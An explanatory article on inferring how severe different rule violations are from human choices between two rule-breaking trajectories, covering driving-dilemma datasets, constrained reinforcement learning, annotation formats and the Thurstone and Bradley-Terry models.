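# Learning how bad each rule violation is from human choices between two rule-breaking trajectories

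## What a violation cost is and why forced choices can reveal it

Machines that act in the world usually have to follow several rules at once, and sometimes no available action satisfies all of them. A self-driving car may have to leave its lane to avoid someone who has fallen in the road. A language model may have to choose between withholding something true and giving a stranger dangerous advice. A list of rules can't settle these choices because every option breaks one, so designers need to know how bad each violation is on a scale that covers all the rules. One way to find out is to show people two courses of action that each break a rule, ask which is worse, and fit numbers to the answers. Psychologists did this with crimes in the 1920s, and researchers in robotics, driving and language-model safety now do it with the behaviour of machines.

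Such conflicts occur on real roads. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, describes two examples. In the first, a scooter rider suddenly fell out of the bike lane in front of a driverless Waymo car. The car could not both miss the rider and stay in its lane, so it swerved left, nearly into the oncoming side. In the second, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to get round a large puddle. Most people would presumably approve of the Waymo's swerve. The Tesla's choice is more debatable, and whether it was right depends on how bad it is to drive on the wrong side of the road compared with giving the passengers a rough few seconds.

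*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, developed for the self-driving company nuTonomy, that has "no concept of infeasibility", so when every outcome is terrible, the car still has to choose the least terrible one.

### How far a rule is broken, and how bad that is

A *trajectory* is the whole course of behaviour being judged, such as a robot's sequence of states and actions, a drive through a scene, or a model's complete answer. A *rule*, or constraint, is a condition that a trajectory should meet. For example, suppose a car is on a narrow two-lane road when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The car is going too fast to stop in time, and the opposite lane is empty. It can cross the centre line (trajectory A) or stay in its lane and pass too close to the pedestrian (trajectory B), but no path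 obeys both rules.

The *violation score* measures how much a trajectory breaks one rule, in that rule's own units, with zero for no violation. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a car that reaches at most one metre into the next lane scores 1 m against the rule "stay in lane". Censi and colleagues point out that a score of 0 or 1 is of little practical use for a 45 km/h speed limit, because a car that must speed for a moment would have no reason to keep the moment short. They suggest scoring the time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

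Scoring each violation doesn't settle which of two different violations is worse. In the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, the score for driving on the wrong side of the road adds up, over time, the area of the car that is on that side. The score for pedestrian clearance is the largest shortfall from the required distance. The two scores have different units, so comparing the raw numbers is meaningless.

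Putting all the scores on a range from 0 to 1 does not help as much as one might hope. Xiao and colleagues do this by dividing each violation by a reference maximum, such as the clearance that their rule would demand at the car's top speed. One hand-drawn trajectory in their case study scored 0.01 on pedestrian clearance and 0.23 on lane keeping. It does not follow that the lane violation was 23 times as bad. The divisors come from geometry and engine power, and nobody's judgement of harm went into them. (The team in fact ranked pedestrian clearance above lane keeping and rejected the trajectory, because another one left the pedestrian enough room.)

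A *violation cost* measures how bad a violation is on a scale common to all rules. A rule's *cost weight* is the violation cost of one unit of its violation score. Anyone can compute a violation score from a map and distance measurements, but a violation cost has to come from somebody's judgement.

### Adding up the costs

The simplest way to get from scores to costs is to multiply and add. Let $v_i(\tau)$ be the violation score of trajectory $\tau$ on rule $i$, and $w_i$ the cost weight of that rule. The cost of the trajectory is then

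$$C(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(\tau).$$

Suppose trajectory A takes the car 1 m over the centre line, and trajectory B leaves the pedestrian 0.5 m less room than the rule requires. All other scores are zero. Then $C(A) = w_{line} \times 1$ and $C(B) = w_{ped} \times 0.5$, and the trajectory with the lower cost is better.

Weighted sums of this kind are common in the field. nuPlan and NAVSIM, two widely used driving benchmarks, combine collisions, clearance, progress and comfort into one weighted score. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same idea in its soft constraints, which each carry a real-valued penalty, and the agent minimises the total. A hard constraint is one the agent must never break. Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums only among rules of equal rank and otherwise use a priority order, in which no amount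 of violation of a lower-ranked rule outweighs a violation of a higher-ranked one.

The formula makes a full metre of missing clearance exactly twice as bad as half a metre. One can relax this assumption by changing the score. Xiao and colleagues square the shortfall at each instant, so that big violations count disproportionately more. The formula also assumes that a given shortfall is equally bad in every context, which is harder to fix. Chang and colleagues checked their rules against human preferences and found a scene in which several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Their default ranking favoured an evasive manoeuvre, but people mostly preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. The same missing half-metre can thus be less bad when someone else causes it. A single weight for pedestrian clearance cannot express that difference,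 so one would have to split the rule in two.

A cost weight also applies only to the scoring method used to fit it. For example, a clearance score that records only the worst moment treats a single near miss as worse than a long string of slight infringements, but summing over every moment can reverse that order. When Chang and colleagues scored the wrong-side rule by the car's centre point instead of its whole outline, 69 of the preferences implied by their ranking changed.

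### The multiplier that looks like a cost

Engineers already have a number that stands in the same place as a cost weight. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to behave in a way that earns a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits: the program should maximise the expected reward $J(\pi)$ of its behaviour $\pi$ while keeping the expected violation $K_i(\pi)$ of each rule at or below some limit $d_i$. The usual technique moves the limits into the objective, with one Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each:

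$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big( K_i(\pi) - d_i \big).$$

Each unit of violation now subtracts the multiplier $\lambda_i$ from the total. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) therefore interpret the multiplier as the agent's average penalty for violating a constraint. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one in which the reward at every step is the original reward minus the multiplier times the safety cost. This result holds under technical conditions that guarantee a unique best behaviour.

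The multiplier has the same form as a violation cost, but its value depends on how well the program meets the constraint, not on anyone's judgment of severity. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) increases the multiplier until the program satisfies the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses each requirement as a target to reach, raising the coefficient when the program falls short of its target and lowering it when the program exceeds it. At the solution, the multiplier measures how much more reward the program could earn if the limit were slightly looser. If the car trains on roads where pedestrians hardly ever come near its route, the clearance limit never binds and the multiplier for pedestrian clearance drops to zero, even though brushing past a pedestrian is still harmful. Tightening the limit until it binds raises the multiplier,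 but the violation is no worse than before.

Constrained reinforcement learning uses a cost weight, and there is a proof of how its value will affect behaviour, but the value has to come from people.

### Why good drivers reveal so little

The obvious source of information is the behavior of good drivers. The field of inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer rules from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure on a grid. The program first plans the shortest route to the goal. The expert took a detour, so the program marks as off limits the cells that its own route used but the expert never visited. It then plans a new route and compares again, repeating until the two routes match.

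The outcome is a map of places the expert does not go, but it doesn't show how bad going there would be, because the expert never went. Papadimitriou and Brown state that earlier methods of constraint inference cannot recover such differences in magnitude, even between rules as plainly unequal in importance as avoiding pedestrians and avoiding tree branches. They are arguing for their own method, but simple arithmetic confirms the claim for a perfectly obedient expert.

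If the car in the running example has time to brake, the driver can also choose a third trajectory, C, which stops behind the pedestrian and waits. C breaks no rule but adds a ten-second delay, which we count as 1 unit of cost. A driver who chooses C shows that $w_{line} \times 1$ and $w_{ped} \times 0.5$ are each at least 1, so $w_{line}$ is at least 1 and $w_{ped}$ is at least 2. We can't tell from this choice which weight is larger, because it fits both $w_{line} = 5$ with $w_{ped} = 500$ and $w_{line} = 500$ with $w_{ped} = 5$. Observing another thousand drivers who wait would not distinguish these two possibilities, though longer waits might raise the minimum weights.

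The theory of penalty methods also implies that perfect obedience does not identify a finite penalty coefficient. *CSPO* (2026) explains that certain penalties with a kink at the boundary of compliance can reproduce the constrained solution exactly with a finite coefficient. Any larger coefficient produces the same behaviour, so perfect obedience shows only that the coefficient is large enough. With smooth penalties, such as a squared violation, exact agreement typically requires the coefficient to grow without bound.

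All this assumes that we know what the driver wanted, and usually we don't. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that it is difficult to tell whether a demonstrated behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both. The driver who waited may dread hitting a pedestrian, or he may have been early for an appointment. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that algorithms in their field commonly avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known. Learning a single reward that includes the penalties is not enough either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such a reward may not transfer to a situation with different dynamics or limits.

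*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset against two rules, safety distance and speed limits, and found frequent deviations from both. Such deviations give some information about how bad drivers consider a violation. A driver who speeds to save a minute, for example, considers speeding no worse than losing the minute. But most of these lapses set a rule against convenience, while the dilemma on the narrow road sets one rule against another. Recordings of conflicts between rules are scarce because nobody wants to stage them. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), a study of preferences between simulated drives, notes that demonstrations are more realistic than simulations but harder to obtain for rare or dangerous scenes.

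### Taking away the way out

Without trajectory C, a person has to choose whether A or B is worse. If A and B take equally long, time does not affect her choice. If she says that passing the pedestrian too closely is worse, then under the additive form $w_{ped} \times 0.5 > w_{line} \times 1$, so a metre of missing clearance costs more than twice as much as a metre over the line. Suppose she then sees a milder version of B, in which the car leaves the pedestrian only 0.1 m less room than it should. If she now says that crossing the line is worse, a metre of missing clearance costs less than ten times as much as a metre over the line. These two answers place the exchange rate between 2 and 10, whereas the patient drivers' choices had not narrowed it at all.

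The difference is visible on a plot with $w_{line}$ on one axis and $w_{ped}$ on the other. The driver's choice to wait rules out everything below and to the left of a corner, but the remaining region contains points at every possible ratio of the two weights. A choice between A and B cuts the plane along a straight line through the origin and discards one side, and with it a range of ratios. If the driver answers further pairs consistently, they narrow the remaining wedge.

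People can compare dangerous violations without anyone being endangered, because the drives can be simulated. Helou and colleagues created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenes, scored each drive against 14 rules, and asked people which of two drives through the same scene was more reasonable. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% broke none. (The team chose scenes to bring out trade-offs, so these figures don't show how cars normally behave.) In one pair, the first drive came far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. None of the 14 annotators preferred the first, although the experts who ranked the rules had placed the wrong-side rule higher. One pair judged by 14 people is limited evidence, but it concerns the relative badness of two particular violations, which we can't learn by watching a driver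 who obeys every rule.

A single answer can be a mistake, and people often disagree, so researchers collect many answers and fit a statistical model to them. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the odds of each answer to the difference in cost between the two trajectories. Whether the fitted numbers can be called violation costs depends on how the researchers presented the choices and on what the model can and cannot determine from the answers. If different people's answers to the same pairs produce different scales, someone has to decide whose scale the car should use.

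## How people are asked to choose between two violations

A *dilemma pair* consists of two trajectories, each of which breaks at least one rule. Researchers show both to a person and ask which is worse, but some pairs are not worth asking about. In trajectory B from the narrow road, the car keeps to its lane and leaves the pedestrian 0.5 m less room than the rule requires. In a second version, B′, the car passes her just as closely and then drifts 0.2 m over the centre line. Almost anyone would call B′ worse. The drift adds a penalty of $w_{line} \times 0.2$, which is above zero for any positive weight, so the answer fits an exchange rate of 2 between the two rules as well as 10 or 10,000.

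Trajectory B *dominates* B′, which means that it is at least as good on every rule and better on at least one. The problem is general. When someone calls trajectory A worse than trajectory B, it follows under the additive formula that

$$\sum_i w_i \big( v_i(A) - v_i(B) \big) > 0.$$

If A has the higher violation score on every rule where A and B differ, every bracketed term is zero or positive, and any set of positive weights satisfies the inequality. An answer can narrow the range of possible exchange rates between rules only if each trajectory is better than the other on at least one rule.

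Some pairs that pass this test are more informative than others. Once a person's answers have placed the exchange rate between 2 and 10, a pair that tests whether it is above or below 50 adds no information. A pair with 1 m over the line and 0.2 m of missing clearance tests whether the rate is above or below 5, so either answer narrows the range. Software can use the answers so far to choose each new pair, a technique called active learning. Helou and colleagues recommend it for future driving datasets, although they did not use it to choose their own pairs.

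When two trajectories break only the same rule, people's choice between them can test that rule's violation score, but it can't show how bad breaking that rule is compared with breaking another. In one such pair from the driving study, both cars came too close to a pedestrian on the road. The first drive was the larger violation by the team's score, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred it. The second car was going much faster, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the clearance their rule requires should grow more steeply with speed.

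### Sixty-five drivers and 1,682 pairs

Helou and colleagues hired 65 annotators for the driving study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and published the data as the Reasonable Crowd dataset. They accepted only people with more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97% and, according to a questionnaire, more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. Applicants also had to pass a test made up of easy pairs. Each question showed two videos of a car going through the same scene in different ways, and the annotator picked the one with the "more reasonable driving behavior". The team collected 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

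Both drives in a pair go through the same scene, so differences in road layout or traffic can't explain a preference. But the drives still tend to differ in several ways at once. The average drive breaks four rules, so most answers give one inequality with several unknown weights, whereas the narrow-road example compares only two rules. Estimating each weight separately therefore takes many pairs. The pairs also provide more evidence about some rules than others. Cars broke the vehicle-clearance and lane rules most often, while collisions and close passes of pedestrians were much rarer, although about 14% of the pairs contained a collision.

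The team rendered the videos with an old version of its simulator, and annotators could not always see clearly whether a collision had occurred. Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from a simulation. In one pair, the car hit another vehicle in the first drive and a pedestrian in the second, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the first. The other five may have disagreed, or they may have missed what the car hit, and we can't tell which from their votes alone. Helou and colleagues suggest that future annotators comment on each choice, which would help distinguish disagreement from misperception.

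Another scene had pedestrians on a crosswalk, and 13 of 20 annotators preferred one of the two drives. The team investigated and found that its list had no rule about giving way at a crosswalk. Fitting cost weights to an answer like that will attribute the preference to rules that are on the list.

Better videos would solve only part of the problem, because people can also change their criteria as they compare. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins, and were then interviewed. They overlooked details that didn't stand out and found it difficult to settle on criteria. One participant first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again, but he changed his priorities after seeing it do so. His early and late answers therefore reflect different severity scales,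 and a model fitted to all of them would recover neither scale.

One interface highlights unusual features of each trajectory, marks the key moments in the video and gives feedback on the labeller's consistency. To compare it with a conventional interface, 42 people labelled 105 pairs each. Those who used the new interface were more consistent and noticed more, but took longer. The same approach could help with rule violations, for example by showing how many metres a trajectory falls short of the required clearance. However, the designer's choice of which differences to highlight may change how heavily people weigh them.

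Helou and colleagues measured agreement on each pair of drives as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total number of votes, so 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity. Agreement was above 0.8 on 763 pairs (45%), meaning that more than 90% of annotators chose the same drive. It was 0.2 or less on 180 pairs (11%), where the vote was split 60 to 40 or closer. The team had deliberately included pairs of varying difficulty.

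The median annotator agreed with the aggregate labels on roughly 84% of pairs. The team produced these labels by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each drive and marking the higher-scoring drive as the more reasonable one. An annotator's disagreements with the labels on the other 16% of pairs aren't necessarily mistakes. If we take the midpoint of each agreement band that the team published, the larger side won about 83% of the votes on an average pair, so a typical annotator would be in the minority about one time in six even when watching carefully.

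### Rankings, groups and sliders

Comparing every item with every other takes $n(n-1)/2$ questions for $n$ items, which comes to 45 for ten violations and 190 for twenty. A person who ranks them from worst to least bad supplies all of those inequalities in one go, because

$$C(\tau_1) > C(\tau_2) > \dots > C(\tau_n)$$

implies the order of every pair.

Ranking and paired choices don't always give the same result. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale* (Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz, 2022), 219 students judged ten offences both ways, and 67% of them found ranking easier. Both methods put the offences in the same overall order, but some of the gaps between them differed. On a scale from 0 for the most serious offence to 1 for the least, the paired choices put threats at 0.98, almost equal to defamation at 1, while the rankings put threats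 at 0.91. These differences are modest, since nearly all the scales passed as alike in a statistical test of similarity.

The question format hardly affects the scale as a whole, but it can reverse a close comparison, as it did in one case in the published tables. When the students had to choose between violent rape and paedophile acts, 67% called paedophile acts more serious, yet the same students on average ranked rape higher.

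Rankings hide inconsistency. Someone who judges pairs can call the first violation worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. A ranking can't record this cycle, so the researcher would miss a sign that the answers are noisy or that no single scale fits them.

Sorting trajectories into groups such as minor, serious and grave is less demanding. Each trajectory in a graver group then has a higher cost than every trajectory in a milder group, and those within a group remain unordered. A person who sorts nine trajectories into three equal groups settles 27 of the 36 pairs and doesn't have to judge the nine closest ones. Papadimitriou and Brown use such group rankings, with a stated minimum gap in cost between the groups.

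None of these answers shows how large a difference is. For this reason Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice between two robot trajectories with a slider. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) defines the answer as a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no preference and either end means a strong one. Verbal grades are a coarser version. If a person calls $\tau_1$ "slightly worse" than $\tau_2$, then

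$$0 < C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2) < \delta,$$

and if she calls it "much worse", the difference is at least $\delta$. Here $\delta$ stands for the point where her "slightly" ends, which the researcher doesn't know and which probably varies from person to person.

Graded answers make it possible to compare gaps. If she uses the slider consistently and moves it further for $\tau_1$ against $\tau_2$ than for $\tau_3$ against $\tau_4$, then $C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2)$ is larger than $C(\tau_3) - C(\tau_4)$. A single forced choice never yields such an inequality. In simulations and two user studies, Wilde and colleagues found signs that robots learn preferences more effectively from sliders than from plain choices.

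### Letting people change the trajectory

A person can also take one trajectory and alter it until she likes it better. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied people who push or pull a robot arm while it works, for example because it is carrying a coffee mug too far above the table. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance and return to the planned path as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat it as evidence about what the person wants. Their program works out a complete new trajectory from the push, by bending the planned path smoothly around the point of contact while leaving its ends where they were. It then assumes that the person prefers the new trajectory to the old one:

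$$C(\tau_{new}) < C(\tau_{old}).$$

The new trajectory doesn't have to be the best one possible, and it may still break a rule. Suppose the software is carrying out trajectory B on the narrow road, and a safety driver nudges the wheel to the left. This reduces the missing clearance from 0.5 m to 0.2 m but takes the car 0.3 m over the centre line. The original trajectory and the corrected one form a new dilemma pair, and her correction shows that she prefers the one that breaks two rules to the one that breaks one. Since $w_{ped} \times 0.5$ must then exceed $w_{ped} \times 0.2 + w_{line} \times 0.3$, a metre of missing clearance is a worse violation than a metre over the line.

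Why didn't she steer further? She may have been content with what was left of the violation, or she may have found the wheel heavy. The model allows for the second possibility with a penalty on effort. Written in terms of costs, the probability of a particular correction is

$$P(\tau_{new} \mid \tau_{old}) \propto \exp\big( -C(\tau_{new}) - \lambda \lVert \tau_{new} - \tau_{old} \rVert^2 \big),$$

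where the last term grows with the distance between the two trajectories and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters. A large change is therefore unlikely unless it saves a lot of cost, and a small one doesn't imply that the person approves of the result.

After each correction, the program adjusts its weights by a simple rule:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha \big( v_i(\tau_{old}) - v_i(\tau_{new}) \big).$$

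The constant $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. The program raises a rule's weight if the correction reduces the violation of that rule, and lowers it if the correction increases the violation. In the example, $w_{ped}$ rises by $0.3\alpha$ and $w_{line}$ falls by the same amount.

The rule assumes that people mean everything they do, which is often false. A person who pushes the mug towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the program would then learn that she doesn't mind a tilted mug. Losey and colleagues offer a second version that guesses which one feature the person was most likely trying to change and updates only its weight. In a dilemma, this restriction can discard the information we want. The driver accepted the line violation to get more clearance. A program that treats the violation as an accident will learn that clearance matters, but not how much of a violation she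 would accept to get it.

People also make corrections in several steps. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that programs that learn during the task usually treat each push separately, while others learn only from the final trajectory. Its method analyzes connected pushes together. This matters for the inequality above because a driver who brakes and then steers may pass through a trajectory worse than the one she started with.

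### When people decline to choose

Some people object to being asked to compare violations at all. For *A Scale of Seriousness of Crimes* (1938), Gorsuch used the method of paired comparison that the psychologist Louis Thurstone had described a decade earlier. He matched 16 categories of crime in all 120 possible pairs and sent the questionnaire, with a sheet defining each crime, to 158 people, most of them professionals such as psychologists, clergymen, teachers and prison administrators. Only 80 returned it. Another 13 sent letters explaining why they could not answer, and many felt unable or unwilling to compare crimes without the details of each case. Gorsuch replied that anyone who assesses a criminal record has to judge it, usually from only the name of the offence.

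He had a point, but the missing replies affect the scale. Only three of the 18 people he approached in the judiciary replied, compared with 14 of the 19 psychologists, though he called all his respondents "judges". The scale therefore represents people who were willing to compare crimes by name, and hardly any of them worked in the judiciary. Videos of drives meet part of the objection because they show the circumstances, but they don't help someone who thinks that nobody should rank such things.

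More often, people answer the questionnaire but can't decide on some pairs. Researchers usually make them choose anyway. The students in the Polish study had to pick one offence as worse even if they thought the two equally serious. If people guess at random on such pairs, the guesses do little harm, because they cancel out over many people and the two offences correctly come out close in seriousness.

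In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with 15 hypothetical questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. The less popular patient in each question received 17% of the votes in the forced group. In the other group, that patient received 11% if we ignore the coin flips and 23% if we count each flip as half a vote for either patient. Neither figure matches the forced group's 17%, and the team rejected both ways of treating indecision (p < 0.01 for each).

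If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin split about 70 to 30 in favour of the more popular patient when the coin flip wasn't offered. This suggests that they already leaned towards that patient and that forcing them to choose revealed it.

People can agree almost unanimously in a forced choice even when most of them consider the difference too small to act on. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The same could happen with violations. If one drive misses the required clearance by 10 cm and another by 11 cm, nearly everyone who can see the difference will pick the second as worse, and a model that treats agreement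 as a sign of a large difference will score the two drives far apart.

People have several possible reasons for not deciding, and what we can infer about the costs depends on the reason. The usual assumption is that the options seem nearly equal. On that assumption, an "equally bad" answer gives

$$|C(A) - C(B)| < \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the smallest difference on which the person will act. McElfresh and colleagues also model people who won't choose because both options are too bad. In that case the answer implies that $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ both exceed some threshold, and leaves their difference open. Other people may hesitate because each option is better in some respect. That is precisely the condition that makes a dilemma pair informative, so people may be most reluctant to answer the questions from which we would learn the most.

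A second survey gives limited support to this worry. Each participant made 40 comparisons between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Of the 106 people in the analysis who had used the coin at least once, 29 were best fit by a model in which people flip when the patients seem nearly equal. Another 22 were best fit by a model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving, and eight by one in which people flip when neither does. Nobody was best fit by the model in which people flip when each patient is better in some respect. A general-purpose neural network was the best fit for 30, but it doesn't explain their reasons. The team fitted the models to only 20 answers per person, and choosing whom to help isn't quite the same as choosing which violation to tolerate.

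The fitted weights for age, drinking and dependants were similar whether or not people could flip a coin instead of choosing. Forcing an answer changed the vote shares on particular pairs, but it doesn't seem to have changed much the rate at which people traded one characteristic for another.

Researchers who replace human judges with language models will see less of this hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) repeated the coin experiment with several models, which chose the coin less often than people did. The models also rarely chose alternative wordings such as "Neither patient deserves the kidney" and "Both patients are too similar", though the wording made a difference for some models. With human judges, it would make sense to offer "equally bad" and "cannot decide" as separate answers, because only the first implies that the violations are close in severity.

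### What people take the question to mean

"Worse" can mean several things. On the narrow road, a car that passes too close to the pedestrian without touching her may do no harm beyond frightening her, but the pass may still be wrong because it put her in danger. Whether anyone is to blame depends on other facts, such as how suddenly she stepped off the kerb. A person could sensibly answer that the close pass was more dangerous, that crossing the line was the more serious breach of traffic law, and that neither was blameworthy. A researcher who asked about only one of these would get good weights for that question but might mistake them for the answer to another.

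Helou and colleagues asked annotators to compare drives by how reasonable they were. In one pair, the car in the first drive changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was not on the road. In the second, it did not change lanes and broke the clearance rule. None of the 14 annotators preferred the first drive, which the team took to mean that the annotators found the lane change too cautious. If asked which drive put the pedestrian at greater risk, the same people might well have picked the second. Weights based on reasonableness include people's impatience with excessive caution, which may be what a car company wants but does not belong in a measure of harm. The study asked only one question, so its data can't show how much the weights would change if the question were worded differently.

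Blame can also differ from harm. In the scene from Chang and colleagues where the pedestrians closed the gap themselves, people treated the missing clearance as less bad. They might not have made that allowance if asked about danger, and would probably have made a larger one if asked about blame.

Even with the wording fixed, people may be judging how well they expect the system to perform, not just the trajectory they see. Developers often use preferences to train a system further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people choosing may wonder how the system will cope. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can either drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road further away. Someone who trusts the car may prefer the cliff road, and someone who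 expects it to wobble will prefer the detour, even if neither video shows an accident. Similarly, on the narrow road, a person who thinks the software steers badly may judge half a metre of missing clearance more harshly than a person who thinks it steers perfectly.

In a simulated driving experiment, one group watched a video of a car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

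The effect was small, however, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the team then equalized the groups at 46 people each. It counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. All the drives were legal, so none of the pairs was a dilemma pair. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about a system can affect preferences, but it provides no estimate of how much they affect judgements of rule violations.

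How researchers should handle such beliefs depends on what the answers are for. For training, Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers' beliefs should match what the system can really do. In one of their simulations, an agent that moved without errors earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labeller assumed error-free movement, but only 3.47 when the labeller assumed that the agent would often move at random. They therefore recommend showing labellers typical recordings of the system before asking for preferences. For a severity scale, the same recordings could distort the results, because an answer that includes the risk of a later crash overstates how bad the violation on the screen is. Researchers could ask people to judge only what they see, but that may be hard. Gorsuch's study did not involve a machine, yet he still thought that respondents placed motoring offences fairly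 high because the category included drunk driving, and they regarded drunk drivers as potential murderers.

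## From choice frequencies to a severity scale

Each dilemma pair produces a vote count, such as 29 to 5. To work out from these counts how severe each violation is, a researcher needs a theory of why people disagree about the same pair. Most of today's methods are based on a theory from Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). Thurstone wanted to know whether the techniques psychologists used to measure sensations would also work on moral opinions.

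### Nineteen offences

Thurstone listed 19 offences, from vagrancy and libel to kidnapping and homicide. He paired each with every other and asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 pairs, even if they had to guess. He was measuring opinion, and he accepted that the students could be quite wrong about the harm each crime does.

Suppose 90% of people think crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% think B is worse than crime C. Thurstone argued that the gap in seriousness between A and B must then be much larger than the gap between B and C. To work out how much larger, he treated each judgement as a measurement with some error. A crime has an average seriousness, but on a given occasion someone may judge it a little more or less serious than that. He assumed these fluctuations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

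A student who compares offences $k$ and $a$ is therefore comparing two fluctuating impressions. If they fluctuate independently, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with an average of $k - a$ and a spread (standard deviation) of

$$s_{ka} = \sqrt{s_k^2 + s_a^2}.$$

She calls $k$ worse whenever this difference is above zero. The proportion of such answers is

$$p_{ka} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k-a}{s_{ka}}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k - a = s_{ka}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{ka}),$$

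where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A vote of 90% corresponds to a distance of 1.28 spreads and a vote of 55% to 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C. Among the students, 75.4% thought forgery worse than bootlegging, which puts the two offences 0.69 spreads apart.

The formula has a separate spread for every pair, and these spreads aren't known in advance. Thurstone assumed that they were all equal and used the common value as his unit of measurement. He admitted that this was theoretically unsatisfactory, but the calculation would otherwise have been unmanageable by hand. The 171 proportions then gave him 171 distances, more than he needed to place 19 offences, so he set each offence's position by averaging its distances from all the others. He arbitrarily put zero at vagrancy, the mildest offence. On the finished scale,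 all four sex offences ranked above every property offence.

To check the scale, Thurstone then estimated a separate spread for each offence. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 with a spread of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 with a spread of 0.613. The gap of 0.711 is 0.94 times the combined spread, so the model predicts that 83% of students will call seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

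This is a good fit, but not quite an independent test, because the same answers produced both the scale and the predictions. It also doesn't support the assumption of equal spreads. If the spread is equal for all pairs, as he assumed when he built the scale, the same gap of 0.711 predicts 76%.

Thurstone also acknowledged that his theory describes one person answering the same question many times, whereas his data came from 266 people who each answered it once. The spread therefore mixes one person's wavering with disagreement between people. A 75% vote could mean that everyone leans slightly the same way, or that three quarters of the students are certain of one answer and the rest certain of the other.

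The scale ranked rape as the worst offence, even though 56% of the students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly. This can happen because the direct comparison is only one of the 18 that determine each offence's position, and rape scored higher than homicide against the other 17 offences. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable. If the students had been evenly split, a majority that large in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

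### The same idea with logistic noise

The Bradley-Terry model changes only the shape of the noise. Suppose a person calls trajectory $\tau_1$ worse than $\tau_2$ whenever

$$\beta\big(C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2)\big) + \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\beta$ is the noise parameter, which is high when choices follow the costs closely. If $\varepsilon$ has a logistic distribution, the chance that it falls below $t$ is $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so

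$$P(\tau_1 \text{ judged worse}) = \sigma\big(\beta (C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2))\big).$$

Taking the logarithm of the odds gives the form in which most people use the model:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\big(C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2)\big).$$

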